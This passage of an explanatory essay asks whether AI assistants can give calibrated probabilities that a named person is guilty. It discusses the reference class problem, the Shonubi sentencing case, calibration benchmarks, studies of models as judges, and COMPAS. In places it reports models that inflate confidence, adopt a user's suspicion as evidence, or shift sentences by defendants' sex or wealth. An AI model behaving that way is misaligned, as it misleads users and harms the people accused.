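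The next day, February 10, Khanna read six men's names aloud in the House of Representatives. NOTUS reports that he gave no evidence against them and said that appearing in the files did not amount to criminal wrongdoing. WRTV's *Rep. Ro Khanna reveals 6 individuals whose names were redacted* adds that a person named in the files may have known nothing about Epstein's crimes. CBS News' *Khanna names 6 men who he says were redacted from Epstein files* reports that the Justice Department later said some of the six had no ties to Epstein. Four of the names turned out to be from a police photo lineup.

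In a photo lineup, the police show a witness a suspect's picture among pictures of people they don't suspect. For those other people, being in the file is no evidence of guilt. A reader who knew only that the six names were on a list with Epstein and Maxwell would have put all six men in a group with a high rate of guilt. Khanna's disclaimer was accurate, but it could not correct this mistake because it left out how the names came to be in the file. An assistant that answers "yes, he is in the files" and adds the same disclaimer leaves the user open to the same mistake.

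### Charles Shonubi's earlier trips

In the 1990s, a federal court in New York used other people's crimes to try to estimate how much heroin one man had smuggled. Charles Shonubi, a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, returned from Nigeria through Kennedy Airport in December 1991. Customs officers X-rayed and detained him for two days, during which he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. A jury convicted him, and under federal guidelines his sentence depended on the total quantity he had smuggled, including on trips he had not been charged for.

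His absences from work suggested eight trips in 15 months, and he could not explain how he had paid for eight tickets costing at least $900 each on a salary of $12,000. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, concluded that the defendant had smuggled heroin on every trip. Weinstein multiplied the 427.4 grams from the last trip by eight to get 3,419.2 grams, and sentenced him to 151 months. The sentencing range for the last trip alone would have been 78 to 97 months.

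In *United States of America v. Charles O. Shonubi*, Cardamone (1993) wrote for the appeal court that the evidence supported inferring that Shonubi had smuggled on his earlier trips. But he found no proof that Shonubi had carried 427.4 grams each time. He required "specific evidence" of quantity, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony, and sent the case back.

Weinstein then obtained records of 117 other Nigerians whom officers had caught at the same airport with swallowed heroin during the same period. They had carried 432.1 grams on average. The government's expert used a computer to pick seven of these loads at random and add them up, repeating the process 100,000 times. He calculated a 75% probability that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams in total on his seven earlier trips. David Schum, a member of a court-appointed panel of experts, put a pound of powdered sugar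 into 103 balloons, imagined swallowing them, and concluded that smugglers would get better with practice. Weinstein settled on a total of between 1,000 and 3,000 grams for all eight trips and imposed the same 151-month sentence.

The appeal court overturned this sentence too, explaining in *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997) that the records described what 117 other people had done and so were not specific evidence about Shonubi. The defense's expert, Michael Finkelstein, had said much the same, although he and a co-author had proposed in 1970 that jurors use Bayes' rule. The court ordered a sentence based on the 427.4 grams, with an increase because Shonubi had lied at his trial.

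Weinstein had pointed out that the 427.4 grams was also an estimate, since a chemist had weighed the heroin in only four of the balloons and multiplied. Newman replied that Shonubi had not objected to it, that it concerned the crime the jury had convicted him of, and that it came from what Shonubi himself had done. The last reason can't fully explain why the two estimates were treated differently, because the court had rejected Weinstein's original multiplication by eight, which also used only Shonubi's own load. A better explanation is that balloons swallowed for one flight are likely to be very similar, while loads carried on different trips may not be.

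The 117 smugglers were also an imperfect comparison group. Officers had caught all of them, but had not caught Shonubi on his seven earlier trips. If heavier loads are easier to detect, his earlier loads were probably lighter than theirs. The simulation also drew each of the seven loads separately from the whole group, but Shonubi's loads, like Tarn's travel and parties, may not be independent. If he preferred small loads, all seven would have been small. The possible totals therefore vary more than the simulation indicated.

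In a 2001 paper, *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?*, Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson argued that the court had no good reason to use statistics about Nigerian smugglers at Kennedy Airport rather than about any of the many other groups that included Shonubi. He was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and the average toll collector presumably smuggles no heroin. Their argument shows that the court needed to defend its choice, but not that all the groups were equally good. Shonubi had just arrived with 103 balloons of heroin inside him, and a group defined without regard to this is clearly worse than one that takes it into account.

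### Hájek's argument

In a 2007 paper, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem arises in different forms for all the main views of probability, not just the frequency view, which defines a probability as a rate within some group.

The classical view counts equally possible cases, so somebody has to decide how to divide up the possibilities. If Tarn is either guilty or innocent, his probability of guilt is 50%. If he might be an organizer, a knowing helper, an unknowing helper or a bystander, and only the first two are guilty, it is still 50%. Adding a fifth case, such as mistaken identity, reduces it to 40%. On the logical view, probability measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, so it changes with the evidence someone includes. A propensity is the tendency of a situation to produce a certain result, but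 Tarn was in several situations at once, as an electrician on a job and as a guest on a trip.

Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. The most permissive require only that these beliefs be consistent with one another, so they have no reference class problem, but they would accept 47% and 0.8% for Tarn as equally reasonable. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why anyone should be guided by the number. Subjectivists who add that beliefs should match known frequencies have to say which frequencies. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar reply to a proposal that doctors treat a patient's probability as a degree of belief. An assistant therefore doesn't avoid the problem by calling its 47% an opinion.

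Hájek offers a partial solution. He thinks that probabilities are always conditional, so a full statement of one includes "given that". The probability that Tarn took part, given only that he traveled with the offender and went to the parties, is 47% if the two are independent. Given only that he is a tradesman who went to the parties, it is 0.8%. These statements do not contradict each other, but Hájek concedes that we still have to decide which should guide our opinion of Tarn.

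Conditioning on everything we know about him is good advice, and it rules out quoting the travel rate while hiding the fact that he is an electrician. But nobody has a frequency for people who share all those facts, so the assistant still has to choose which of the groups it can count to base its estimate on.

### Choosing the class by judgment or by formula

In a 2007 article quoted by Cheng, the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo wrote that the choice between reference classes would be a matter for "argument and, ultimately, judgment". They concluded that mathematical models can't measure how much a piece of evidence is worth. They saw little gain over ordinary reasoning if a model's result depends on a choice that people must make without it.

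In *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference*, Nance (2007) conceded that reference class problems are everywhere but defended the mathematical models. He denied that their users had ever assumed that each item of evidence has one correct class that an analyst can pick without judgment. In his view, a witness or theorist may choose a class, reason formally from it, and let others dispute the choice.

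Nance seems right that a calculation can be worth something even if it requires judgment, because people can give reasons for their choice of reference class. The woman who took John Hope Franklin for an attendant at his club used race as her reference class. Franklin told her that all the attendants wore uniforms, so she could have chosen a much better class by looking at his clothes. Similarly, Tarn's travel deserves to be taken seriously because people who plan a crime together need to meet, but that reason doesn't apply if he flew out to repair a fuse box. Allen and Pardo's point is strongest when two sensible people have given all such reasons and still disagree.

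Cheng hoped to replace some of this judgment with a formula. He noticed that choosing a reference class is like fitting a curve to data. A curve with too many bends follows random noise and predicts new cases badly, while one with too few misses the real pattern. Similarly, a group that is too narrow gives a rate based largely on chance, while one that is too broad leaves out relevant facts. Statisticians use formulas called model selection criteria to balance a curve's fit against its complexity.

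The best-known formula, the Akaike information criterion, adds a penalty for each rate a model estimates to a measure of how badly the model fits the data, so lower scores are better. Using one rate for all 5,000 people in the records scores 562. Adding a separate rate for tradespeople lowers the score to 528, while adding one for travelers instead lowers it to 498. Travel is therefore the better way to divide the records, which favors the 47% for Tarn, provided that travel and parties are independent.

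That improves on intuition, but the scores measure how well each division predicts guilt among all 5,000 people, so they can't show that the travelers' rate is right for the ten travelers who were also tradespeople. If all ten were innocent, dividing by travel would still give the better score, though its answer would be badly wrong for them. We could divide the records by both travel and trade, but only if we knew how many of the ten were guilty.

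Cheng acknowledges that nobody knows how to find the best model. He thinks courts can manage without it, because each side proposes a class and the court only has to decide which is better. In his example, a woman with cancer sues over a chemical spill. She compares herself with women under 50 who have no family history of cancer, while the defendant points out that she smokes. Someone asking an assistant about Tarn will often describe only the travel, and Tarn isn't there to mention that he is an electrician, so the assistant would have to look for the class he would propose.

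Colyvan has since developed a different response with Steele. In *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, Steele and Colyvan (2023) argue that people distrust verdicts based on bare statistics partly because they doubt the model behind the number. In the bus puzzles, for example, the company's share of the traffic may be different at the hour of the accident, and a timetable could easily settle that. An assistant could treat its choice of reference class with the same doubt and ask for the most easily obtained fact that would change the answer, which in Tarn's case is why he traveled.

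### Reconciling two forecasters

The difficulty remains even if the assistant is well calibrated. Suppose it gives 7.5% to everyone in the records who went to the parties. Of these 535 people, 40 are guilty, so the assistant is well calibrated for the group. But if travel and parties are independent, 16 of the 34 travelers among them are guilty, so 7.5% is far too low for those travelers.

Hu uses this point to criticize the claim that a calibrated risk score "means the same thing" for everyone who receives it. A score may be calibrated among men and among women but miscalibrated among electricians or people who travel. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group, because we can always define a group as the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong.

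That proof depends on groups that nobody can identify without already knowing the answers. Roth and Tolbert consider only groups that are large enough to measure and that a forecaster can identify from the data. They argue that, with this restriction, disagreements between forecasters become easier to resolve when there are many people to predict, though a single person's case remains unsettled.

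Suppose one model relies on travel and another on occupation, and both have made predictions about thousands of people in many investigations. We collect everyone to whom the travel model gives about a 47% chance of guilt and the occupation model about 0.8%, and find out how many were guilty. The two predictions are 46 percentage points apart, so at least one model must be wrong by 23 points or more for this group, whatever the true share is. If 20% were guilty, for example, both models would be badly wrong. We then correct the models and look for another group on which they disagree.

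Roth and colleagues published this procedure, called Reconcile, in 2023. Each correction lowers the model's average Brier score. The score can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, and by then the two models give similar predictions for almost everyone. In Roth and Tolbert's example, the models start with Brier scores of at most 0.1. With known outcomes for about 34,000 people, the procedure needs at most 800 corrections to bring the predictions within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of people, with 95% confidence.

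This is the most rigorous of the remedies, and it would help a company test an assistant on many old cases. But it needs known outcomes, and nobody ever establishes the guilt or innocence of most people named in seized records. Agreement within 5 percentage points is also too loose when guilt is rare, because it would treat 0.8% and 5% as the same. By Roth and Tolbert's formula, bringing the models within half a point of each other would take about 3,200 times as much data, or more than 100 million people, which is far more than any criminal's address book lists. Better methods might need fewer.

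Roth and Tolbert also say that Reconcile can't solve the problem for one individual. Tarn may be among the 5% about whom the models still disagree. Even if they agree about him, both might omit the most important fact, such as the fuse box. A life insurer can accept this because it needs to be right about its customers on average, but someone deciding whether Tarn is a criminal is interested only in him.

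### Giving several answers instead of one

An assistant could just report all three of Tarn's results, which is more honest than choosing one without explanation. Levi (2010) gives some support to this approach in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*. He distinguishes base rates that a person must adopt as a probability from those that a person may adopt, and he allows a probability to be indeterminate. An indeterminate probability is different from the average of the results, which would be about 18% for Tarn. The average has no justification, since it would change if somebody thought of a fourth group, and it is not the rate of guilt in any group he belongs to.

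But "between 0.8% and 47%" may still give the user false confidence that the right answer lies in that range. The rate among the ten traveling tradespeople could be anything from 0% to 20%. If the parties have their usual ratio of 8 within that small group, Tarn's probability of guilt is between 0% and 67%. He could therefore be more likely guilty than innocent, even though all three of the original results are below 50%.

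A range is more useful when every reasonable reference class leads to the same decision. In Shonubi's case, the guidelines set a higher sentence for a total of at least 1,000 grams. He would have reached that total by carrying an average of 82 grams on each of his seven earlier trips, and the other smugglers averaged more than five times as much. Weinstein could therefore be fairly confident that Shonubi had carried at least 1,000 grams without knowing exactly which smugglers he resembled, although that inference would not have met the appeal court's demand for specific evidence. A total of 3,000 grams would have required about 368 grams a trip, which is close enough to the smugglers' average that the choice of reference class matters a great deal.

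No such agreement exists for Tarn, so an assistant would do better to present the rates as facts about groups. It could say that one in ten of the people who traveled with the offender took part, that one in a thousand of his tradespeople did, and that it doesn't know how many people belonged to both groups. The user could then look for a passenger list. If the list showed that 40 tradespeople had traveled instead of ten, at most 5% of them could be guilty. The user could work this out without knowing who the two guilty tradespeople were.

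## Whether an assistant's estimates would be accurate, and how anyone would know

An assistant's calibration can be judged only over many answers, so a verdict on Leon Tarn, the invented electrician, would reveal little about it. Researchers have tested AI systems on many factual questions and forecasts of public events, and the best systems now do well on some of these tests. There is less evidence about estimates of guilt, and it is less encouraging.

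### How to measure calibration

The usual way to check probability estimates is to group similar ones and compare each group with the actual outcomes. For example, an assistant might assess 100 suspects, and somebody might later establish whether each one was guilty.

| Assistant's estimate | People | Guilty | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% | 0 points |
| 80% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 30 points |

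The assistant was right about the first group and overconfident by 30 percentage points about the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of people in each bin. Here it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 30, or 12 percentage points. Real tests often use ten bins of equal width, and drawing the bins differently can change the result.

The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, averages 0.19 over these 100 people. If the assistant had said 50% instead of 80% for the second group, it would have scored 0.154. Somebody who knew only that 26 of the 100 were guilty, and said 26% for everyone, would have scored 0.192. The assistant's overconfidence therefore cancelled nearly all the benefit of telling the two groups apart.

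If 26% of the people in a test are guilty, an assistant that says 26% for everyone has a calibration error of zero, but its estimates are useless for deciding whom to suspect. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about models that report a constant level of confidence. A test has to check both whether the estimates are right on average and whether guilty people get higher ones than innocent people.

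Brier scores also depend on the questions. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes. But of the 5,000 people in the records that name Tarn, 50 were guilty, so somebody who said 1% for each person would score 0.0099 without knowing anything about any of them. When guilt is rare, a low Brier score shows skill only if it is lower than the score for giving everyone the base rate.

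### Factual questions and open problems

Some models are well calibrated about their own answers to factual questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. Some questions required arithmetic or picturing moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for something the model could not know, such as the color of a particular Madrid kiosk on a given day.

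| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| Someone who guesses and always says 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The volunteer had internet access but only one minute per question, so the comparison is weak evidence about people in general.

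On the unknowable questions, models usually gave a confidence of 25% and were right more often than that. Their caution is reassuring, but they could get 25% from the number of options, since a blind guess among four has that chance of being right. A question about Nora Vell's guilt doesn't come with four options, and an assistant that treated "guilty" and "innocent" as equally likely would start at 50%.

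*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found more overconfidence. GPT-5.6-sol was about 98% confident on average but right only about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Evidence about a real suspect is usually buried in long files or among many search results.

The largest error was on open mathematical problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to resolve each of 87 conjectures in geometric analysis, then had it try, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of them. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and answering 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. Predicting one's own success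 at mathematics is a different task from judging whether a bookkeeper is guilty, but the result is a reason not to assume that a very capable model's confidence is well calibrated.

### Forecasts of events

AI systems have done better at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. AI systems had improved quickly. An earlier post from the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.102 for Grok 4.20 a year later. Superforecasters were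 then still 0.017 ahead of the best models.

Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, disputes the comparison, though it has an interest in the matter. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the humans answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different ones since, so the institute has to adjust the scores for how hard the questions were. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

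Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots in a direct contest by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Most people who ask about a suspect will use a general assistant rather than a specialized bot, but Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems.

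Some of this skill may come from copying other people's forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its prompt. Market prices are useful to copy because traders lose money when they are wrong. But there is no market on whether Vell helped with the invoices. An assistant that looked for other people's opinions of her would find rumors, which people can usually spread without facing a penalty if they are wrong.

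Forecasters who do well on ordinary questions may not do well on every other kind. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. He also describes AI progress as an anomaly that good forecasters, human and artificial, have underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, that year, and AI did solve one. One surprise at 5% proves nothing about calibration, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that a forecaster can be reliable in most fields and unreliable in one.

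### Models as judges of guilt

*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* comes closest to testing estimates of guilt, though its models gave verdicts rather than percentages. The models read accounts of the facts from South Korean criminal judgments, 1,291 convictions and 2,121 acquittals. These accounts largely follow the prosecution's charges. An earlier system, trained partly on invented innocent defendants, classified 83% of the acquitted people as guilty. The paper's method reduced this to 17% with the model that suited it best.

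The method adds a "lawyer", the same model instructed to argue for the defense. The lawyer challenges the judgment at three stages: whether the act fits the definition of the crime, whether something justified it, and whether the person was responsible. We can see the lawyer's effect by comparing each model with and without it.

| Model | Acquitted people called guilty: without lawyer | With lawyer | Convicted people called innocent: without lawyer | With lawyer |
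|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% | 17% | 10% | 31% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 30% | 1% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 46% | 45% | 19% |

These are small, old models. The gains were smaller on two commercial models. GPT-4.1-mini called 58% of acquitted people guilty, down from 60%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash called 62% guilty, down from 77%.

These rates show how strong a model's "guilty" verdict is as evidence. Without the lawyer, Qwen's verdict was "guilty" for about 90% of the people the courts had convicted and 84% of those they had acquitted, a likelihood ratio of just over 1. With the lawyer, the ratio was about 4. If that ratio applied to Vell, such a verdict would raise her probability of guilt from the 1% base rate to about 4%. Adding the lawyer led Llama to return "guilty" for more of the innocent people but also for many more of the guilty ones, so its ratio rose slightly, from 1.5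 to 1.7.

The instructions affected the results as much as the cases did. With a milder version of the lawyer, Qwen called 59% of the acquitted people guilty instead of 17%. When the researchers added the lawyer to the earlier trained system and ran it on another set of cases, the system acquitted nearly everybody, including 99.6% of the guilty. An AI company could therefore get almost any rate of false accusations by rewording a prompt, and it would need cases with known outcomes to find out which wording was best.

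Acquittals in these files also don't always mean that the person had nothing to do with the event. In about 31% of them, the court found a justification such as self-defense or held that the person was not responsible. A user who asks whether somebody was "involved" is therefore asking a different question from the one the verdict answers.

Details that should be irrelevant can change a model's judgment. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth or the judge's age, and asked 16 models for a prison sentence. Changing a detail altered the sentence in more than 15% of the judgments on average. In the main analysis, 14 of 15 models showed significant bias, often in the same direction as earlier research had found in human courts. Where sex made a difference, for instance, women usually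 received shorter sentences. Models that reproduced real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased.

Because sentencing presupposes guilt, this study can't show how far wealth or sex would shift an estimate for Vell. But it gives a reason to test for such shifts, since users will often mention details like these when describing a person.

The skill of whoever argues the case also matters. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) chose 15 appeals on which human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 versions of the same or other models acted as judges. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should have won about half the time if only the case mattered. Stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate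 beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

A judge should be open to good arguments, and these were hard questions of law with no agreed answer. Suttle and Lillis also warn that a model may seem hard to persuade only because it can't tell good arguments from bad. But both sides had an advocate in their experiment, whereas an assistant gets only the accuser's side when a suspicious neighbor describes Vell to it.

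A statement from the accused may not help them. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with assigned backgrounds and politics in 500 invented cases, and compared their verdicts with and without a statement from the defendant. The verdict stayed the same about 70% to 80% of the time. For 15 of the 20 models, the statement made the verdict harsher on average. The simulated jurors were more lenient toward defendants from backgrounds like their own. Because the models were told to play these roles, some of this may reflect the roles rather than the models' own bias.

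In *Judge AI*, however, Posner and Saran (2026) gave language models a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges favored a defendant whom the file portrayed sympathetically, although the portrayal had no legal relevance. GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, and other models mostly did the same. Models can evidently disregard an irrelevant detail when they have a full case file and a clear legal rule to apply, but somebody who asks about Vell's dinner supplies neither.

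### Base rates and loaded questions

An estimate for Vell depends heavily on the 1% base rate, and findings conflict on whether models use base rates. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 ignored base rates about as often as people do. But Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned almost as Bayes' rule requires. They told the models that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, learned that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated again.

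This was an easy test of base rates because the models nearly always said that no nurses perform surgery. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so any prior leads to 100%. More worryingly, Claude's answers depended on the order of the questions, even though the evidence was the same. When Vitali and Banaji first asked how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, Claude later gave a probability of exactly 100% in all 210 conversations. When they asked for the probabilities first, its typical answer was 95%.

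Both models also condemned a hypothetical person who had reasoned from base rates just as they had. A model that condemns judging people by group statistics might leave those statistics out when it assesses a suspect. This would be a serious mistake in Vell's case, because the group statistic is what makes her guilt improbable.

A user may also build the suspicion into the question, asking why Vell helped Orrin instead of whether she did. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) tested an adjustment that made six models' confidence more reliable on ordinary factual questions, but problems remained on questions with a false premise. The test used trivia and common misconceptions, not accusations, and the models included GPT-4o and others from the same period, so newer models may do better.

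*BASIL* (2025) offers a way to measure a related fault, agreeing too readily with the user, by treating it as a departure from Bayes' rule. If a user with no private information says that Vell is surely guilty, that opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1, and an estimate of 9% should stay at 9%. If it rises to 30%, the assistant has counted the user's suspicion as evidence.

### Why good calibration may not carry over to guilt

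Most suspicions are never resolved, unlike almost all questions in a forecasting tournament. The few that reach a verdict are unrepresentative because investigators drop weak cases. Suppose an assistant estimates a 30% probability of guilt for each of 1,000 people, and exactly 300 of them are guilty, so it is perfectly calibrated. Courts eventually decide 200 of the cases, correctly convicting 150 people and acquitting 50. Anyone who checked the assistant's estimates against these verdicts would find that 75% of the people tried were guilty and conclude that 30% was much too low. If its developers then raised the estimates to 75%, the assistant would greatly overstate the case against the 700 innocent people.

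Courts make mistakes, and an acquittal means only that the prosecution failed to prove guilt. The verdict on Amanda Knox changed three times. If developers train and score an assistant on verdicts, it will learn to predict verdicts, including the wrong ones. Suppose that 4 of every 100 people convicted on a certain kind of evidence are innocent. An assistant that gave each of them a 100% probability of guilt would get a perfect score, while one that gave the correct figure, 96%, would score slightly worse. Hu and colleagues found that more accurate models were more biased, which fits this concern.

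Writing about crime is also lopsided. According to *OBJECTION!*, most of the legal text used to train language models describes the facts as prosecutors saw them. News archives may have a similar slant if reporters cover arrests more often than dropped charges. Suppose the police arrest 100 people and later clear 40 of them. Newspapers report 90 of the arrests, including those of 36 people who are later cleared, but they report only 20% of those clearances, or about 7. A reader of the archive could easily conclude that 8% of arrested people turn out to be innocent. Of the other 83 people in the archive, who still appear to be under suspicion, about 29, or 35%, have been cleared.

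An assistant may also have the wrong person. Suppose it finds an old fraud conviction under the name Nora Vell, which would raise her probability of guilt to 60% if the record were hers. If three women in the region have that name and nothing else links the record to any of them, the chance that it is hers is one in three. The estimate should then be about 26%, which averages a one-third chance of 60% and a two-thirds chance of 9%, the probability if the record isn't hers. Factual quizzes seldom involve this problem, because a question usually has only one correct answer and nothing else shares that answer's name.

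### A test that someone could run

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the gold standard for testing a forecaster as asking questions that nobody can answer yet, waiting for the answers, and scoring the forecasts. To test estimates of guilt this way, a prosecutor's office could pick people at random from everyone whose name came up in new investigations, including those whom detectives soon ruled out. Staff would summarize the evidence on a fixed date, replace the real names with invented ones, and ask the assistant for the probability that each person committed one precisely worded offense. They would lock the estimates away until the investigations and trials had ended.

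The office should ask the assistant about each person in several ways. One version of the question could be neutral, another could assume guilt, and others could change the person's sex or wealth or add a defense argument. The office should then compare the assistant's Brier score with the detectives' score and with the score from giving the base rate for every person. If the assistant doesn't beat the base rate, looking at the evidence hasn't made its estimates any more accurate.

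The office would need a large sample. It would need about 250 cases in which the assistant estimated an 80% chance of guilt to measure what percentage of those people were guilty, to within 5 percentage points either way. Checking low estimates would take more cases. If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of being guilty, about 10 of them will be, but chance alone could easily make the number 4 or 16.

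A company could get a faster answer by testing its model on closed cases that ended after the model's training cutoff. But *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) cautions that controlling for the cutoff date can't prove that a model never saw anything about the outcome. Disguising the names would help, though a model might still recognize a famous case. The people who write the case summaries must not know the outcome either, or they may include hints of it.

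Testers could also give the assistant the files from recent exonerations, as they stood when the court convicted, to see whether it can doubt a persuasive but mistaken case. They would need to mix in convictions that later evidence, such as a new DNA test, had confirmed. If every defendant in the test were innocent, an assistant that always estimated a 1% chance of guilt would score very well.

For some offenses, random audits can avoid the missing outcomes entirely. A hospital could choose suppliers at random, have the assistant estimate the chance that each had sent false invoices, and then audit all the chosen suppliers, whether or not anyone suspected them. This works for invoices because the paperwork survives, but it wouldn't work for a murder or a conversation at a dinner.

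Researchers could also test assistants in invented worlds. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position and change one thing. Researchers could similarly simulate a town with a crime in it and have a perfect record of who did what. This would show whether an assistant can reason from the clues, but the designers would choose the town's rates of guilt and friendship.

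Even a very good result from the prosecutor's office would cover only people whom investigators had noticed and whose cases had been resolved. It would be little evidence of how accurate the assistant is about a neighbor who has never been under investigation. Because the names would be disguised, the test also couldn't measure how often the assistant confuses two people or repeats gossip about a real person. A serious criminal case can take years, while AI companies replace their models within months, so most users would be asking a different model by the time the results arrived.

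## What risk scores for people have shown

Parole boards, courts and police forces have given people risk scores for almost a century, and researchers have often checked what later happened to those people. Most of the scores predict what will happen to a person, so they can't show how well anyone estimates past guilt. But they are evidence of how officials use scores. Two of the best-documented systems scored people partly by whom they knew.

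### How an actuarial tool works

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He scored each man on 21 facts, such as his work record and how many accomplices he had, giving a point for each one that tended to go with success on parole. Only 1.5% of men with at least 16 points broke the terms of their parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four points. A parole board could add up a new prisoner's points and look up the rate for men with similar scores.

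Developers of actuarial risk tools still follow much the same steps. They choose an outcome, such as a new arrest, and a follow-up period, such as two years. They then collect records of people whose follow-up period has ended and calculate how strongly each fact correlated with the outcome. Unlike Burgess, they usually give stronger predictors more weight. They test the finished formula on people whose records they didn't use to build it, and publish how often the outcome occurred in each range of scores. If police arrested 40 of the 100 people who scored seven to nine points, the tool's estimate for the next person with eight points is 40%.

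Formulas like this have a good record against experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing them with clinicians' judgment, and in almost all of them the formulas did at least as well. That is some encouragement for people who want assistants to give numbers, but an assistant that reads about Nora Vell's dinner and replies "9%" has not looked her up in a table or applied fixed weights to the facts. It may treat the same dinner differently next time, and its estimate is closer to a clinician's judgment than to a formula's result.

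A 2012 review in the *BMJ* of tools for predicting reoffending covered 73 samples, with 24,827 people in all. According to Engineering Evil's *Concerns over accuracy of tools to predict risk of repeat offending* (2012), a repost of the journal's announcement, the tools identified low-risk people very accurately, but the reviewers found too little evidence to base decisions on detention, sentencing or release on a tool alone. Identifying low-risk people accurately is easier when offending is rare.

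### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about risk scores concerns COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use. Its developer, Northpointe, calculated the scores from 137 questions that defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's May 2016 investigation, reported that the company kept its exact calculations secret.

The news organization compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among defendants COMPAS had rated higher-risk, similar shares were arrested again, 59% of white defendants and 63% of Black defendants. But *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) found that COMPAS's mistakes differed greatly by race.

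| Mistake | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label, among people with no new arrest | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| Lower-risk label, among people with a new arrest | 47.7% | 28.0% |

Northpointe replied that the tool was unbiased because defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. ProPublica answered that things looked very different to defendants the tool had wrongly classed as future criminals.

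Both sides had their figures right, but they measured different things. Northpointe measured how many people in the higher-risk category had a new arrest, while ProPublica measured how many people with no new arrest had been in the higher-risk category. Confusing the two is the same error as the prosecutor's fallacy. The 44.9% is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest who had been in the higher-risk category. Of all Black defendants in that category, 37% had no new arrest.

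An invented example shows why a tool usually can't satisfy both sides. In each of two groups, 60% of people labeled "high" are arrested again, and so are 20% of people labeled "low", so the labels are equally well calibrated for both groups. The groups differ only in how many people get each label.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| "High" label | 500 people, 300 with a new arrest | 250 people, 150 with a new arrest |
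| "Low" label | 500 people, 100 with a new arrest | 750 people, 150 with a new arrest |
| Base rate of new arrests | 40% | 30% |
| "High" label, among people with no new arrest | 200 of 600, or 33% | 100 of 700, or 14% |
| "Low" label, among people with a new arrest | 100 of 400, or 25% | 150 of 300, or 50% |

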